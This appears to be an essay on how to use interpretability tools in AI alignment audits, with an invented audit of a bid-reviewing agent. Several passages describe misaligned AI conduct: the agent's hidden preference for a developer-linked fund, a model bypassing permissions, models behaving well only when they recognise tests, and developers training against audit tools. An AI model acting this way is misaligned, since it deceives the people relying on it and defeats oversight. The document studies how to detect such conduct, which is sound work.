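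The strongest version of a hypothesis predicts where an effect will appear and how large it will be. For example, removing a neuron that responds to curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neuron is. Leavitt and Morcos also state the rival prediction that if the network spreads curves over many neurons, silencing that combined pattern should do more damage than silencing single neurons. They advise researchers to distrust a picture in proportion to how intuitive it feels, and to measure effects across many cases instead of showing a few striking ones.

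Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, applied similar ideas to a model that predicts colorectal cancer patients' risk from tissue images. They treat a heat map as a measurement and use "explanation" only for a description that predicts the model's output. According to an explanation they drew from earlier analyses, well-organised tissue and immune cells lower the risk score, and tumour cells invading fat raise it. They slid a small window across the tissue to bring one more feature into view and recorded how the score changed.

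Fat among the tumour cells raised the score, as predicted. But healthy glands also raised it, often to very high values, and immune cells sometimes did. Sliding the window also pushes other tissue out of view, so this test isolates the effect of one feature less well than swapping a side marker does. Schirris and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to predict whether the model's score for an image would be high or low from a description of the image and an explanation of the model. The detailed explanation scored 0.62, where guessing would score 0.5. A two-sentence version mentioning only tumour cells and immune cells also scored 0.62, and an irrelevant one about cows and camels scored 0.55. The extra detail made the explanation more convincing but not measurably more predictive, although the test may have been too coarse to detect a difference.

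Lee and colleagues require an interpretation to be reproducible and predictive as well as falsifiable. A reproducible method finds the same mechanism each time, and a predictive one correctly predicts behaviour on new inputs. They rated four families of tools, and none met all three requirements. Probing came closest, passing on reproducibility and getting a "maybe" on the other two. Sparse autoencoders failed on reproducibility, partly because the features they learn depend on the training data. In one case they cite, a feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text. A developer could fairly object to an audit finding that disappears when a second auditor trains a new autoencoder.

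Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a checklist for papers: a precise goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness that fits the goal, a concrete use, and an evaluation with the people who will use the tool. They had a language model classify 617 papers from three leading conferences. It classified 77% as proposing a new method, but only 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve and 11% as including a user study. A tool's publication is therefore little evidence that it will work for auditors.

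*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state which behaviour they want to explain, on which inputs, and what kinds of explanation they will consider. They should report their uncertainty and compare the result with suitable controls. The control can be a fully randomised network, but researchers can also randomise one block of layers, rotate the activations at random or shuffle the labels, none of which requires retraining a large model. They should also state whether their claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, which helps prevent a mismatch between what they measure and what they claim.

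Based on the CHIVE experiments, Karvonen and colleagues propose two rules for developers' own reports. Developers should treat a causal claim based on a tool's output as only suggestive, and confirm it where possible by changing the prompt or the activations. They should also separate what the tool revealed from what a reader could already see in the transcript.

### Limited assurance

When accountants audit a company's annual accounts, they give *reasonable assurance* and state positively that the accounts are fair. For a cheaper review, which could easily miss something, they give *limited assurance* and typically write only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong. With this wording, they report that they found no material errors without claiming that there are none. The same wording suits an alignment audit in which an interpretability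 tool finds no flaw, especially if the auditor adds how often the tool detects flaws that are present.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks or months testing a system mainly from the outside. The sample verdict starts with how much time and what access the auditors had, then gives their finding: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". The paper also lists what an audit at each level can't detect.

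Auditors first use interpretability at the second level, where they have access to a model's internals and look for hidden abilities and other behaviour that could distort test results. The third level adds comprehensive interpretability research, with full access over several years. Brundage and colleagues judged in January that the top two levels weren't yet feasible. Their levels specify access and methods, but not how many flaws an interpretability tool may miss or how many false alarms it may raise. Two auditors could therefore both meet the third level with tools of very different accuracy.

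*Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) argues, more optimistically, that interpretability can supply causal evidence that outside overseers need and that is hard to get from behavioural tests. But the tools tested in CHIVE hardly ever produced causal claims, so that evidence would have to come from intervening on the model. The paper also proposes trial interpretability audits on medium-sized open models, which would be a good opportunity to measure the tools' error rates.

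### Removing named doubts

Many proposals for AI assurance use a *safety case*, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) warns that safety cases for AI alignment borrow the name and basic idea but differ considerably from established practice.

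One established form is *eliminative argumentation*, in which confidence in a claim grows as engineers remove specific reasons for doubting it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three kinds of doubt, or "defeater". Suppose a developer argues that a COVID-19 classifier ignores the side marker because the marker is dark on its heat maps:

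- A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a marker swap that changes the diagnosis.
- An *undermining* defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a finding that the method often leaves important features dark.
- An *undercutting* defeater is a gap in the reasoning. Even if the maps are accurate, a classifier that ignores this hospital's marker may respond to another hospital's.

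Fifty more dark maps would not remove any of these doubts. An auditor could address the undermining defeater by measuring the method's sensitivity on classifiers known to use the marker, and the undercutting defeater by testing other hospitals' markers.

Engineers must still decide when a doubt is small enough to ignore. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says this is often a matter of judgement, and engineers may describe their final confidence only as "adequate". In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in a small part of an argument that a model can't help with cyberattacks. That part had seven independent components that all had to hold, so 95% confidence in its conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). The researchers doubt that developers can often reach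 such figures.

Eliminative argumentation also can't remove a doubt that nobody has raised, so Barrett and colleagues want people outside the company to look for defeaters. Outsiders can miss flaws too, as they did with the source tag on the horse pictures.

### An invented audit

An auditor can combine these rules into a single procedure. Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that reads suppliers' bids, each hundreds of pages long, and recommends whether to accept them. The developer says the agent judges bids on their merits and has no hidden loyalties. The auditor has a tool that turns the agent's activations into text, and initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer is wrong.

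"On their merits" is too vague to refute, so the auditor and the developer agree on the more precise claim that, if the price, quality and delivery terms stay the same, no other change to the supplier's description will shift the agent's acceptance rate by more than 5 percentage points.

The auditor then writes down what result would count against the claim. For each of 200 bids, the tool will describe the activation at one layer just before the agent gives its recommendation. A language model will list every reason in the descriptions other than price, quality and delivery. If the same reason appears for enough bids, the auditor will treat it as an alarm. Before the auditor runs the tool, a colleague reads the agent's transcripts and records any suspicions, so that the final report can show what the tool added.

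To choose the threshold, the auditor needs models whose flaws are known. The auditor trains 100 sound models to accept or reject bids by a fixed formula that uses only price, quality and delivery. Their answers match the formula on at least 99% of new bids, so any other factor, even one the auditor hasn't thought of, can have little influence. Some of these models also have harmless oddities, such as an unusual writing style, because oddities can set off false alarms, as they did in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise. The auditor trains another 50 models to favour suppliers with a trait that isn't in the formula, strongly enough to break the 5-point limit.

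| Bids needed for an alarm | Flawed models flagged | Sound models flagged | Likelihood ratio of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 200 | 30 of 50 | 35 of 100 | 1.7 |
| 60 of 200 | 20 of 50 | 4 of 100 | 10 |

The auditor chooses the threshold of 60. A sound model counts as a false alarm if *any* reason reaches the threshold, so the 4% rate already accounts for the many possible reasons. If the auditor found nothing and then tried three more layers, the 4% rate would no longer apply, and the auditor would have to run the tool on all four layers of the sound models too.

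Now the auditor runs the tool on the agent. For 74 of the 200 bids, the text mentions that the supplier belongs to Harrow, a fund that has also invested in the developer. As another control, less strict than the sound models, the auditor makes 20 copies of the agent and randomises the layers just before the one the tool reads. No reason appears for more than 22 bids in any copy, so the mentions of Harrow probably reflect something the agent learned (the p-value is 4.8%).

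The alarm raises the probability that the claim is false from 20% to 71%. But this figure relies on a false-alarm rate estimated from four false alarms in 100 models, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9%. The likelihood ratio would then be about 4, and the alarm would raise the probability to only 53%. Neither probability is high enough to refute the claim.

The auditor therefore takes 400 new bids from suppliers that Harrow owns and makes a copy of each, replacing Harrow with a similar fund that has no link to the developer. The agent accepts 62% of the original bids and 49% of the edited ones. With a standard error of about 3.5 points, the true difference is probably between 6 and 20 points, which is above the 5-point limit. Replacing one unconnected fund with another changes the rate by only one point, so the act of editing doesn't explain the difference. The claim is false,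 and anyone can check this by repeating the test without the tool.

### How the result changes the verdict

The audit could have turned out differently. The table gives suitable wording for each outcome.

| Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Alarm, and the edit has a large effect | "The claim is false. Replacing Harrow with a similar fund lowered the acceptance rate from 62% to 49%." |
| Alarm, but a precise test finds little effect | "We found no effect of Harrow's ownership above 5 points. We did not test every other feature." |
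| Alarm, but no clean edit is possible | "The tool's output suggests that ownership matters. Four of 100 sound models also set off an alarm. We could not test the effect, so the claim remains in doubt." |
| Silence | "Nothing came to our attention that contradicts the claim. The tool detected only 20 of 50 planted preferences." |
| Sound models set off as many alarms as flawed ones | "The tool cannot test this claim, and we draw no conclusion from its output." |

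An auditor also needs enough data when an edit appears to have no effect. If the agent had accepted 51% of the unchanged bids and 49% of the edited ones, with 400 bids in each version, the true difference could still have been as large as about 9 points. The auditor would need roughly 2,100 bids in each version to reduce the margin of error to 3 points and conclude that the effect was probably within the limit.

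If the tool found nothing, the probability of a hidden preference would fall only from 20% to 14%. Even that drop may be overstated, because the auditor measured the 40% sensitivity on planted preferences, which may be easier to find than natural ones. The auditor should therefore write "planted preferences" rather than "preferences" in the verdict.

Auditors should also include the agent's version and the date in each verdict. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that a finding lapse automatically when an assumption no longer holds, for instance after the developer retrains the model.

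### Objections to the procedure

An auditor who trains 150 models for one question can use them again for other agents of the same design, so the number is less excessive than it may seem. *AuditBench* also shows that researchers can make dozens of flawed models from one open model. An auditor who lacks the resources for any controls can still use the tool to choose what to edit, but can't estimate how likely the tool is to be right when it flags a problem or when it doesn't.

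Reviewing alarms can also take more time than auditors have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found only the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 77 working years. The first scan was still useful because it removed 98% of the transcripts and Claude could review the rest. The right threshold for an alarm therefore depends on how much work the next check takes. If someone has to edit a long document by hand to check each alarm, the tool must raise far fewer false ones.

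Some claims can't be tested with an edit that changes only the factor in question. For example, a developer might report in a system card that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it viewed doing so as illegitimate. Developers can partly test this, for example by telling the model explicitly that the bypass is forbidden and checking whether it stops. But if it stops, it may be obeying the instruction rather than acting on a changed view of the bypass. Karvonen and colleagues add that many of these readings are taken after the model has acted, and that a representation of past deception may differ greatly from an intention to deceive.

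When the evidence for a claim about intent is weaker, auditors can report it with less confidence, describing the behaviour as established and the motive as suggested. A better intervention may also become available later. For example, Leavitt and Morcos wanted to know whether networks need neurons that respond selectively to one class of images. Removing such neurons from a trained network couldn't answer this, because the network had learned to depend on them. Leavitt and Morcos instead trained new networks with a penalty for selective neurons, and these networks often performed as well or better.

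Developers may also train a model until a known tool stops flagging a flaw, even if the flaw remains. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should protect their criteria against gaming. In the invented audit, the auditor could keep the layer and the threshold secret until the audit is over, then publish them so that others can repeat the audit. Access to training records would help the auditor check whether the developer had optimised against the tool.

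Such training makes the tool miss more flaws, so finding none becomes almost worthless as evidence, and the sensitivity measured on other models no longer applies. A reported flaw would still be informative, since a developer who trains against a tool has no reason to make it raise false alarms. The edit would work as before, unless the model has also learned to recognise edited bids.

The most serious objection to requiring an intervention is that it could lead auditors to ignore a correct warning, since an agent might be dangerous in a way that nobody can safely or cleanly test. This is a good reason to use different thresholds for different decisions, but not to call an untested claim refuted, because auditors can act on a suspicion without presenting it as a finding.

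### Investigating, delaying and declaring safe

An auditor needs very little evidence to investigate further. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its rules because the purpose of such work is to generate hypotheses. Leavitt and Morcos likewise accept that a tool may only suggest a hypothesis for another method to test. One odd phrase in a tool's output justifies reading a transcript if reading it takes ten minutes. The auditor should still record how many of these phrases led to no finding, so that others can judge whether the tool saves time.

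Delaying a release does more harm, so the alarm should have a measured false-alarm rate. Suppose that releasing a flawed agent would do four times as much damage as a delay, and that the delay would prevent all of it. A delay is then worthwhile if the probability of a flaw is above 25%. The initial probability of 20% wouldn't justify a delay, but the probability after the Harrow alarm would, whether it is 53% or 71%. The delay should last only as long as the edit takes, which may be a few days.

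If a flawed release would do 20 times as much damage as a delay, the threshold for delaying falls to 5%. The initial 20% probability would already justify a delay, and it would fall only to 14% if the tool found nothing, so no result from the tool could change the decision. Brundage and colleagues similarly say that the level of assurance should depend partly on how much harm errors would do.

Declaring a model safe requires the most evidence, and these tools provide very little of it. To reduce the probability of a hidden preference from 20% to 1%, the auditor would need seven tools as good as the one in the example, and all seven would have to find nothing. Their errors would also have to be independent, which is unlikely if all seven analyze the same activations. After one tool finds nothing, the probability is still 14%, about 20 times the 0.7% that Barrett and colleagues could allow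 for each component of their argument.

Developers can combine several kinds of evidence instead. Anthropic judged unknown severe, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" based on four lines of evidence. Taken alone, two support only "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Barrett and colleagues also suggest that several different arguments for one claim might make high confidence easier to reach. But this works only if the arguments wouldn't all fail for the same reason. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could distort both the current assessment and the assessments of earlier models.

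An auditor can reach a favorable verdict and still acknowledge some doubt. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". An auditor could justify similar wording with strong evidence that a model can't cause serious harm, or that other safeguards would stop it. Jurkovic and colleagues relied mainly on the argument from limited capabilities, which will weaken as models improve. An auditor can't replace that argument with the fact that today's interpretability tools found no problem.
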